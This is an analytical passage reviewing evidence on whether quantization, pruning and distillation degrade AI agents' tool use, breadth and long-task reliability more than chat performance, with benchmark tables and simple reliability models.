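A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. With randomness turned off, it picks the token with the highest score. Rounding the weights shifts all the scores a little. If the correct token leads its strongest rival by m, and rounding changes that lead by η, the new lead is m + η, and the model's choice changes only if this is negative. If rounding usually changes the lead by less than 0.3, a lead of 5 is safe, but rounding could reverse a lead of 0.1.

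*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to explain the errors of quantized agents. When quantization makes a wrong token more likely than the correct one, the wrong token was already almost as likely, so the original model probably chose it sometimes too. Quantization should therefore make existing mistakes more frequent and create few new kinds.

Rounding can make a model choose its second most likely token. In chat, that token is often a harmless synonym, but for an agent it may mean calling a different tool. This is one reason to expect the same amount of rounding to hurt agents more.

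However, the size of the effect is hard to predict. If the shifts from rounding average out to zero, they also turn some narrowly wrong choices into right ones. Rounding then does net harm only when a model has more narrowly right choices than narrowly wrong ones, and its average accuracy doesn't show how many of either it has.

### ACBench

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran the first broad test in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* They evaluated 15 compressed models on ACBench, a collection of 12 tasks that covers tool use, workflow generation (breaking a job into steps), long texts and what they call real-world applications. They report that 4-bit weights lowered performance by 1% to 3% on workflow generation and tool use, but by 10% to 15% on the applications. The applications are the closest to agent work, so these figures look like good evidence that compression degrades agentic ability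 first.

The detailed results are less clear. The applications are text adventures, planning puzzles, simulated science experiments and two sets of tool tasks, and the main measure is how much of each task the model completes. The table compares versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, by their simple average across the five sets.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Tool-use score | Average progress on applications |
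|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 70.1 | 26.6 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| Unstructured pruning, SparseGPT | 62.2 | 21.0 |
| Unstructured pruning, Wanda | 62.3 | 18.8 |
| 2:4 pruning, SparseGPT | 44.6 | 9.8 |
| 2:4 pruning, Wanda | 53.1 | 3.9 |

With AWQ, a gain on the text adventures offset a loss on the science experiments, so the average barely changed. GPTQ lowered the average by about 10%. On a second model, InternLM2.5-7B, GPTQ raised the average slightly and AWQ lowered it slightly. Each set has only 20 to 90 scenarios, so chance could explain differences of this size. The 10% to 15% loss does not appear consistently.

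The pruning results fit the claim much better. Unstructured pruning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's tool-use score by about 11% but reduced its progress on the applications by 21% to 29%. Pruning in the 2:4 pattern lowered the tool-use score by 24% to 36% and progress on the applications by 63% to 85%. The comparison is rough because the two scores use different scales, but the gap is wide. After magnitude pruning, the model could do almost nothing on either test.

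Part of the damage is to formatting. The 2:4 SparseGPT version scored 59 when it could write its plans as ordinary text, but 6 when it had to write them in JSON, a structured format that software can read. The original scored 67 both ways. An agent gives its commands in formats like JSON, so it can fail to act even when its plan is reasonable. SparseGPT and Wanda did little harm to this model's workflow generation, where it only has to describe the steps.

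The quantization method can matter more than the number of bits. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.69 on workflow generation both at 16 bits and at 4 bits with AWQ, but only 0.36 at 4 bits with GPTQ. A gap this large may come from a poor conversion rather than a general weakness of 4-bit weights.

The models are also small (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) and old (early 2025 or before), and they were weak agents even before compression. The uncompressed Qwen2.5-7B did not finish a single text adventure. Developers commonly train a model further after pruning to recover lost ability, but Dong and colleagues did not.

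### Extra errors behind an unchanged score

Jang and colleagues tested newer and stronger models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 families, with 9 to 35 billion parameters. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests by talking to a simulated customer and calling tools. The telecom tasks have an extra difficulty because the customer has tools too, such as a check on whether the phone can send picture messages, and the agent has to ask the customer to use them.

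The researchers tested four models on both retail and telecom tasks and two more on telecom only, for ten combinations of model and domain. They ran each combination through 114 tasks four times at 16, 8 and 4 bits, or 456 episodes at each precision. The simulated customer always ran at 16 bits, so only the agent's precision changed.

Using 4-bit weights did not significantly change the final score in any of the ten combinations. For seven, the researchers could rule out a change of more than 7.5 points in either direction. For the other three, all with Gemma models, the results were too uncertain to rule out a change that large.

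The logs show a different picture for Gemma-4-31B in telecom:

| Gemma-4-31B, telecom | 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with repair prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| Share of calls to tools outside the agent's list | 19.5% | 38.3% | 2.9% |
| Failed calls per episode | 1.45 | 3.64 | 0.21 |
| All tool calls per episode | 7.3 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| Episodes that ended because of too many errors | 5 | 46 | 0 |

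Almost all of the bad calls named real tools that belonged to the customer. The agent itself tried to run checks on the phone instead of asking the customer to run them. The 4-bit version made 1,646 such calls and the 16-bit version made 649, but only three of the 1,646 named a tool that the 16-bit version had never tried. The near-tie account predicts this pattern.

The score barely moved because τ²-bench allows many failed actions before it ends an attempt. An agent can make nine failed calls and still get full marks. The 4-bit agent made more mistakes but usually had a chance to correct them, and both versions had a recovery rate of 55% after at least one failed call.

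Jang and colleagues rescored the logged episodes with smaller error budgets, counting an episode as a failure if it went over. The 4-bit version was 1.3 points behind with ten errors allowed, 7.5 points behind with five, and 16.7 points behind with two. In the other nine combinations, the gap widened by no more than 0.2 points.

This is good evidence that a final score can miss real damage, although the large effect comes from a single combination. The researchers also calculated the effect from old logs rather than running the agents again under the smaller budgets. A strict budget is more realistic for many jobs, because an agent that deletes the wrong database or sends money to the wrong account can't rely on nine more attempts.

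### Which models suffer

Only two of the ten combinations showed a significant rise in errors. One of them was Qwen-3.5-27B in telecom, where the share of bad calls rose from 0.26% to 1.21%, which is still small.

Jang and colleagues argue that the models at risk are those that already make a certain mistake at 16 bits. The evidence for this is mixed. The mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 began with almost the same rate of bad telecom calls as Gemma-4-31B, but its rate rose only from 19.3% to 23.1%, which was not a significant increase. Qwen-3.5-9B began with a higher rate than Qwen-3.5-27B and did not get worse. A high error rate at 16 bits is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't predict how much damage to expect. The researchers did not record token probabilities, so they could not check directly whether the extra errors came from close decisions.

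At 8 bits, no score fell significantly, and Gemma-4-31B's share of bad telecom calls was 17.0%, slightly below the 16-bit figure.

That result applies to 8-bit weights. Some systems also round the activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it runs. *Towards Efficient Agents* (2025) reports that an agent with both weights and activations in 8 bits did much worse on HLE, a set of very hard exam questions, and needed 3.5 times as many retries. Each pass through the model was 45% faster, but the agent took longer to reach a solution.

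The 4-bit Gemma agent made 29% more tool calls per episode than the 16-bit original, for about the same score. Weight-only quantization does not reduce the operations per token, so the extra calls would probably make the 4-bit agent use more of a cap on operations than the original.

### Repairing the damage

Much of the harm to Gemma-4-31B was easy to undo. Jang and colleagues changed the harness to catch invalid calls, show the agent the error and ask for a corrected call, up to three times. This almost eliminated invalid calls and raised the 4-bit agent's score to 71.3%, above the 16-bit agent's 66.7% without the repair prompt and close to its 68.9% with it. The other four models given the repair prompt showed no significant gain at any precision.

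This repair works because software can check a tool's name against a list, but that check won't catch an agent that chooses a valid tool for a bad reason. *SteerDistill* (2026) examined cases where quantized agents overlooked a requirement or a condition in their environment, for example by trying to read a file before entering its folder. When the agents retried without guidance, they found a correct action at only 9.6% of the points where they had gone wrong, compared with 82.3% when a full-precision model guided them. *SteerDistill* uses such guidance to train the quantized model, so developers may be able to repair some of this damage too, though doing so requires extra training.

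How well quantized agents appear to recover from tool failures also depends on how researchers score them. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models on 20 tasks with temporary tool failures. With one prompt, the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.5 points higher when Hu counted only the tasks each version could complete without failures, but the 8-bit version scored 28.3 points higher when Hu counted every task. For Qwen2.5-7B, which version did better depended on the prompt.

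### The collapse below 3 bits

Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three Polish-language models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, quantized at levels from 8 bits down to 2. Each model had to answer Polish requests using a simulated weather service with five tools, whose names and settings were in English. In many of the 67 tasks, one tool call depended on the result of another.

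| Tasks passed | 8 bits | 6 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 81% | 84% | 75% | 54% | 72% | 4% |
| Bielik-Minitron 7B | 45% | 46% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 15% |
| PLLuM 8B | 19% | 18% | 10% | 22% | 22% | 1% |

All three models collapse between 3 and 2 bits, and none gets steadily worse before that. The 7B model's results stay flat within the margin of error from 8 bits to 3. Prejzner has no explanation for the 11B model's dip at 4 bits, and the difference between its 4-bit and 3-bit results is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

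At 2 bits, the 11B model often answered immediately, making up a temperature or a forecast without calling any tool, while the 7B model usually took several steps before failing.

Prejzner originally hypothesized that quantization harms agentic ability earlier than general quality, but ran no matching test of general quality, so the hypothesis remains untested. The collapse at 2 bits can't settle the question, because earlier studies that Prejzner cites also found severe losses on ordinary benchmarks at 2 to 3 bits.

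Single results in this study also need caution because the table comes from one run per model and precision, with randomness turned off. When Prejzner turned randomness on and ran the 8-bit 11B model three times, the model passed 49, 48 and 8 of the 67 tasks. Two runs of the same model can therefore differ much more than its 8-bit and 3-bit versions do.

### An 11B model and its pruned 7B version

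Bielik's developers made the 7B model by using structured pruning to cut the 11B model from 11.0 to 7.35 billion parameters, then distilling the original into the pruned model. At 8 bits, both models passed 14 of the 15 easy tasks. On the 52 harder tasks, the 11B model passed 40 and the 7B model passed 16.

This looks like the loss that the argument predicts, but some of it again came from formatting errors. In some chains, the 7B model began writing the tool's name in the wrong field when a third tool was involved, and the software rejected the call. A simple automatic repair raised the 7B model's total on the harder tasks from 16 to 24 but did not change the 11B model's.

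Other failures were more fundamental. In one group of six tasks, the agent had to use the first city in a list not sorted by distance. The 11B model passed all six, and the 7B model passed none.

The comparison also shows that compression can save compute on easy tasks but use more on hard ones. The 7B model needs about a third fewer operations per token than the 11B model. If both models used the same number of tokens per attempt, the 7B model would save about a third of the compute on the easy tasks. On the harder tasks, assuming that failed attempts can simply be repeated, it would need about 11% more compute per completed task than the 11B model with the repair, and about 66% more without it.

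This comparison covers only one pair of models. The developers also gave the 7B model its own final training, so pruning and distillation may not have caused the whole difference.

### Short and long tasks on the same compressed model

The best way to test the claim would be to compress one model and compare how much performance it loses on short tasks and on long ones. Prejzner's results allow a small version of this test, since they include 18 chains of two or three calls and 22 longer ones with at most six calls each.

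| Chains passed | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11B, short (of 18) | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| 11B, long (of 22) | 20 | 8 | 15 |
| 7B, short (of 18) | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| 7B, long (of 22) | 6 | 5 | 4 |

In both models, performance drops more on long chains than on short ones. This is the most direct support for the claim in any of these studies, but it is weak. Some of the chains share the same prompt, so the totals overstate the number of separate tests. The long Polish chains all involve the list of cities, so they differ from the short ones in more than length. And the 11B model does much better on long chains at 3 bits than at 4, which would be odd if rounding steadily reduced its ability to handle them.

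Dong and colleagues' results are mixed. In one of their tests, a model has to answer many questions in a single long reply. The AWQ version of Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same as the 16-bit version on multiple-choice questions (64.4 against 64.7), but its score fell from 61.3 to 52.7 on mathematics problems, which take several dependent steps. With GPTQ, the multiple-choice score fell more than the mathematics score. Their tests of reading long documents are hard to use. On one set of questions about stories, the uncompressed InternLM2.5-7B scored 0 and its 4-bit version scored 25, which suggests that something went wrong with the uncompressed run.

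A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, examined models that reason at length before they answer. Prejzner and *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) both report that 4-bit weights did little harm in that study, and that losses were larger at lower precision, on harder tasks and in smaller models. This is only indirect evidence about agents, because harder tasks are not necessarily longer.

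Mehboob and colleagues tested coding agents that could run their programs and revise them up to five times. On 115 contest problems, 4-bit weights caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of four models, but they changed how one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, reached its score. Over three runs, the 16-bit version solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 by running it, while the 4-bit AWQ version solved none without running code and 25 by running it. As with Gemma-4-31B, the chance to try again made up for the damage. The largest model's accuracy fell from 13.9% to about 11%, a borderline result that a bigger test might confirm.

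Jang and colleagues checked whether quantization does more damage as an episode goes on. The 4-bit version of Gemma-4-31B made bad calls at 1.3 to 2 times the rate of the 16-bit version at every stage of the conversation, and both rates were lower when the context was longest. In this test, quantization raised the risk of each decision by a similar factor early and late, but a longer job would still contain more decisions and so more chances for a bad call. The typical telecom episode also lasted only about 16 turns, far shorter than a job that would take a person days.

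### Consequences for the erosion rate

These results don't justify assuming the same performance loss for every compressed agent. On τ²-bench, the effect of 4-bit weights ranged from no measurable damage to an increase of about 19 percentage points in the share of bad calls, depending on the model and task. In the worst case, a change to the harness undid most of the harm.

Developers also can't repeat the savings from quantization every year. A developer who has gone from 16 bits to 4 can't go much lower before reaching the collapse that Prejzner found. Any harm to agents from that step is therefore more like a constant handicap, which delays the cap's erosion only once, than one that grows every year. The handicap didn't grow in the one comparison between generations. Qwen-3.5-27B made significantly more bad telecom calls at 4 bits, but its successor, Qwen-3.6-27B, did not.

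## Breadth in small and distilled models

A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one instead of shrinking a finished model. This can cut the operations per token many times over, and developers can repeat it with each generation, so it affects the erosion rate more than quantization does. Small models come close to large ones on well-known science and mathematics tests. They often fall much further behind on less familiar work, but this happens on short puzzles as well as agent tasks. Training on examples of agent work closes much of the gap, at least for work of the same kind.

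### What breadth means

Breadth is the ability to succeed across unfamiliar domains, tools and situations. A model can score high on average on known benchmarks without it. Suppose a large and a small model both score 90% on exam questions and common programming problems, but the large one completes 80% of tasks in unusual software and the small one 40%. A benchmark of exams and programming problems would not measure this difference in breadth.

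Measuring breadth takes tasks that developers have not trained for. Held-out tests, whose questions are not public, come closest, although a model may still have practised similar work. An overall rating can hide a lack of breadth even when it draws on many tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, computes its ratings from a formula:

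chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Each model has a single θ for all domains, so a model with very uneven abilities can get the same rating as one that is equally good at everything.

### How distillation works

The developer gives the teacher many tasks and records what it writes. The student then goes through each record, predicting one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely. In mathematical terms, training minimises

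loss = −Σ log p(teacher's token | everything before it)

where p is the probability that the student gives to that token. In another version, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These carry more information than the one token the teacher chose, but the developer needs access to the teacher's internal scores.

For an agent, each training record is a trajectory containing the instructions, the teacher's tool calls and their results. Developers usually leave the tool results out of the training loss so that the student learns to act rather than to reproduce the tools' output.

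The training loss covers only the situations in the records. In other situations, the student's behavior depends on its earlier training and on whatever carries over from the records. Even within the recorded tasks, a student makes mistakes that its teacher would avoid, and the records may contain few examples of how to recover from them.

Small models also have less room in their weights for facts. A general method such as long division takes up the same space however often the model uses it, but each unrelated fact takes up more. A small model is likely to keep the facts that come up often in training and lose rare ones, such as the settings of an obscure program.

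A cap on operations only loosely limits how many facts a model can store, because storage depends on all of the model's weights, not just the active ones. A mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, can store far more facts than an ordinary model with 3 billion weights, while using about the same computation per token.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

CAISI (2026) ran the same tests on GPT-5.5, the cheaper and slightly older GPT-5.4 mini, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) added another open-weight model.

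| Test | Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public science questions | 96% | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | Public science questions | 79% | 74% | 74% | 75% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public software repairs | 81% | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 32% (estimate) | 39% |
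| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private abstract puzzles | 79% | No score | 46% | No score |
| PortBench | Private programming projects | 78% | 41% | 44% | 42% |

GPT-5.4 mini scores 5 to 9 points below GPT-5.5 on science questions and software repairs, but 37 points below it on PortBench and 39 on the hacking challenges. In PortBench, an agent rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check the result.

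Some of this contrast comes from the percentage scale, which compresses differences near 100%. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5's odds of a correct answer (24 to 1) are 3.6 times those of the mini model. On PortBench the ratio is about 5, which is not much larger. But on FrontierScience and SWE-bench Verified, where neither model scores close to 100%, the ratios are only 1.3 and 1.6, so the gap does vary a good deal between tests.

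The gap is much wider on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, although both involve programming with tools over many steps, so agency alone does not explain the difference. The reason could be that SWE-bench Verified is public and developers know it well, but PortBench may also be harder. The hacking challenges are public too, yet the gap on them is as wide as on PortBench.

The ARC-AGI-2 result weakens the claim that agents are especially affected. The puzzles are short and need no tools, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 33 points below GPT-5.5, nearly the same as its 34-point gap on PortBench. If cheaper models are weak on anything unfamiliar, a fixed cap would stay effective longer against unfamiliar chat tasks as well as agents.

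The choice of tests also changed how far DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to be behind US models. In DeepSeek's own results, it was about as capable as US models released two months earlier, but in CAISI's it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Earlier models had the same weakness on agent work. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek V3.1 was furthest behind on software engineering and cyber tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, later scored below older US models on CAISI's agentic tests in the same two fields.

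OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, which weakens these comparisons. GPT-5.4 mini is presumably much smaller than GPT-5.5, but its training may also differ. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is not a small model, has almost the same pattern of scores. Size may therefore matter less than what developers train for.

*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison within one generation of models. Agents had to find exact figures in 1,435 scanned volumes of US Treasury records, using a simulated Dropbox and a tool that turns scans into text. Most of the 70 questions are new, and all but three remain private. In the same harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8% of its attempts and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 41.9%.

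On clear scans the two were close, at 62% and 54%. On the 20 questions with very blurry scans, Opus still solved 60% but Sonnet only 12%. With so few questions the exact figures are uncertain, but a test with clean documents would have missed most of the difference. It also wiped out Sonnet's price advantage. Sonnet cost $1.19 per attempt and Opus $1.56, which comes to $2.84 per solved question for Sonnet and $2.41 for Opus. (All of the researchers work at Veris AI, which built the simulated Dropbox.)

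Small models can do very well on a familiar kind of tool-use test. In the τ²-bench runs by Jang and colleagues, Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B, which has 3 billion active parameters, scored 98.2% on telecom tasks but only 59.9% on retail. A related model with 27 billion active parameters scored slightly lower on both, so the low retail score is probably not due to too few active parameters.

### How far open-weight models trail

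Several organisations measure how many months open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. This is only an indirect guide to small models, because the best open-weight models are huge. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes even in a compact 4-bit format, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The article covers a Mozilla report that also looked at models that run on less hardware. On a general capability index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

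The lags are still useful for comparing kinds of task. All the estimates in the table date from 2026.

| Kind of task | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May |
| General capability | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | CAISI, May |
| General capability | About 6 months (GLM-5.2) | CAISI, July |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September |
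| Time horizon | 4.4 months | Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware, September |
| Cyber, short tasks | 4 to 5 months | AISI, July |
| Cyber, long attacks | Nearly 7 months or more | AISI, July |
| Cyber, combined | About 4 months (GLM-5.2) | CAISI, July |
| Cyber, combined | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October |

The combined cyber estimate from October comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The visual estimate comes from a furniture-assembly test in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The general lag may have shortened since then. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December.

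*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the only study here that separates short tasks from long ones within one field. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. The institute also had the models attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. On that task, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a closed model released seven months before it that had not been among the best at cyber work.

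This would be expected if efficient or imitative models lose their long-horizon abilities first. But AISI treats it as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan, and it warns against drawing inferences about other capabilities from its cyber results.

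Kimi K3 soon narrowed the gap. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 browser vulnerabilities, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading US models did so on about 20. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That would make sense if the teacher's outputs contained few such attacks, but UK AISI and CAISI did not test this.

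Other results, however, suggest that open models lag no further on agentic or long tasks than they do overall. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber tasks, most of which are agentic, but about six months behind overall. Mozilla found a 4.4-month lag on time horizons, which are supposed to capture long work, and this is close to Epoch AI's general figure. Mozilla also calculates that the time horizons of open models double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

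In a November 2026 test by the security company A Security, two Chinese models did not lag behind closed models on newly built targets, which no model could have trained on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted vulnerabilities per run, while GLM-5.3 and the best of five closed models each found 86%. But A Security's software gave each model a list of leads to follow, which made the work narrower than an open-ended attack, and none of the closed models came from Anthropic.

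A longer but constant lag on agent work would delay the cap's erosion by a fixed amount of time, without slowing it after that. In AISI's cyber tests, the lag shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

### Training small models on agent work

If student models fall behind because their training examples cover too little, broader examples should help. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WorkFactory*. They built 112,686 office tasks from 612 occupations, had GLM-5.3 attempt them, and trained three small Qwen models on the records, which typically contain about 63 tool calls each. The table shows each student's scores before and after training.

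| Test | GLM-5.3 (teacher) | 4B | 35B, 3B active | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (rating) | 1646 | 661 → 1375 | 879 → 1565 | 975 → 1612 |
| JobBench | 66.4 | 4.7 → 39.9 | 28.9 → 62.4 | 37.8 → 63.1 |
| Workspace-Bench | 61.8 | 26.9 → 51.3 | 47.1 → 56.5 | 49.4 → 59.2 |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | 31.1 | 1.7 → 11.8 | 7.1 → 21.2 | 10.2 → 26.6 |

The model with 3 billion active parameters closed 89% of its gap to the teacher on the first two tests, 64% on the third and 59% on the fourth. This is strong evidence that small models can learn broad agent work. But size still seems to matter, because the 4B model had the same training and reached less than two thirds of the teacher's score on JobBench and under 40% on OfficeVal.

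The test tasks are new, but they are too similar to the training tasks to show breadth. All four tests consist of office work, and the agents used the same two harnesses as in the training records. The 27B student beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, on all four tests. It may be better at office work, or it may have picked up habits from its teacher that score well on these tests. The choice of teacher also mattered. With 30,000 tasks, the 3B-active student reached a rating of 1483 when it learned from GLM-5.3, but only 1248 when it learned from a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

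Some of the improvement also came with longer runs. On GDPval, the 3B-active student took about 86 turns per task after training, up from 25. Its operations per token did not change, so it probably used several times as much computation per attempt.

Small models are improving quickly even without this training. Zeng and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size as their 27B student. It scored 62.1 on JobBench and 23.5 on OfficeVal, compared with 37.8 and 10.2 for the older Qwen3.6-27B before training. That is a large gain on agent work at a similar number of operations per token, but these scores don't measure how many tokens each model needed.

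In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues argue that small models are good enough for most of the calls an agent makes, because most calls are narrow and repetitive, and that an agent can call a larger model when it needs general ability. Most of the team worked at Nvidia, which sells AI chips and publishes its own small models, so the company gains if more businesses run agents on small models.

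The argument for using small models in agents applies to most calls, but the remaining calls matter a great deal under a compute cap. Suppose a model with 3 billion active parameters handles 90% of an agent's tokens and a model with 100 billion handles the other 10%. The average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.7 billion active parameters per token, about an eighth of what the large model would need alone, yet the large model still accounts for 79% of the operations. Once a small model handles the routine work, the agent's erosion rate depends mainly on how fast the compute needed for difficult calls falls.

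Some dangerous work may need little breadth. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Eight skills and a test of two

A small loss in each skill can add up to a large loss on a job that needs many of them. Suppose an agent has to search, read a scanned table, write code and use five other skills, once each. A small model retains 95% of its teacher's ability in each skill, which means that it succeeds in 95% of the cases where the teacher would. If its failures are independent, then compared with the teacher it completes

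- 0.95² ≈ 90% as many tasks on a test that samples two of the skills
- 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% as many of the full jobs

If the small model needs a tenth of the teacher's compute per attempt and the agent can repeat failed attempts, the compute per completed task falls 9-fold on the test but only 6.6-fold on the job. The test therefore overstates the saving by a factor of 1.36. If efficiency improves 3x a year, this difference would delay the cap's erosion by a little over three months.

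The delay is longer if the test samples the skills that the developer trained hardest. With 99% retention in those two skills and 90% in the other six, the student does 98% as well as the teacher on the test but only 52% as well on the job, and the delay is about seven months. If one skill is missing, the student never finishes the job, even with repeated attempts. However, failures in different skills may tend to occur on the same difficult jobs. If they always did, the student would complete 95% as many jobs as the teacher, and the test would be accurate.

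These delays happen only once if retention stays constant, as assumed here. If retention in all eight skills fell from 95% to 93% in a year, a 3x improvement measured on the two-skill test would be about 2.6x on the job. The evidence does not point to such a decline. AISI's cyber lags shrank, and Qwen's 27B models improved sharply on office work from one version to the next.

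## Reliability over many steps

The eight-skill example used each skill once, but a long job may need the same skill hundreds of times. A drop in reliability too small to notice on a short test can then halve the length of job that an agent completes. Repetition magnifies improvements just as much, so job length alone doesn't make efficiency gains reach agents more slowly. But in controlled experiments, small models fall behind large ones as the number of steps grows, even when both do a single step almost perfectly.

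### From one step to many

Suppose an agent completes each step with probability s, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the job. It then completes a job of n steps with probability

P = s^n

Solving for n gives the job length at which the agent succeeds with a chosen probability P:

n = ln(P) / ln(s)

An agent that gets 99.5% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a job of about 138 steps. Lowering that rate by half a percentage point, to 99%, halves the job length to about 69 steps. On a test of 200 one-step questions, the better agent would make one error on average and the weaker agent two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 4,700 questions for each agent.

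Real agents often notice a mistake and fix it. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, the chance that a step ruins the job falls from 1 − s to (1 − s)(1 − r). The table shows the effect on the example, assuming repairs take no extra work.

| Success per step | Errors repaired | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | None | 138 | 45 |
| 99% | None | 69 | 22 |
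| 99.5% | 90% | 1,386 | 446 |
| 99% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99% | 80% | 346 | 111 |
| 99% | 95% | 1,386 | 446 |

Repairing 90% of errors makes both agents' horizons ten times longer, but the weaker agent still completes only half as many steps. If the weaker agent repairs only 80% of its errors, its horizon is a quarter of the stronger one's. If it repairs 95%, the two horizons are equal. A cheap model that makes more mistakes can therefore match an expensive one if it is better at fixing them. In the customer-service tests by Jang and colleagues, 4-bit weights did not change one agent's recovery rate, though the test allowed so many errors that the agent's extra mistakes did not show in the results.

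### A constant failure rate

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data on software tasks. He measured a task's length in minutes of skilled human work instead of steps and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and its half-life is its 50% time horizon, T50. For a task of length t:

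P = 2^(−t / T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. By the same formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord found that this one-parameter curve fit the data roughly as well as METR's two-parameter curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, whereas the one-parameter curve implies about a third. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

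The half-life model fits some later results badly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 failed more of the short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and its success rate then fell more slowly as tasks got longer.

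### Does the failure rate change during a task?

One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Survival analysts often describe a changing failure rate with the Weibull curve:

P = exp(−(t / c)^k)

Here c sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Fergus Hamilton estimated k to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. After seeing such results, Ord changed his mind in February 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on.

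Zhao objects that the same curve can come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and the agent's half-life is four hours on the easy ones and 30 minutes on the hard ones. The agent then completes 55% of one-hour tasks, 38% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted to the one-hour result would give 30% for two-hour tasks and 9% for four-hour tasks. The agent therefore seems to get more reliable as it works, although its failure rate is constant within each task.

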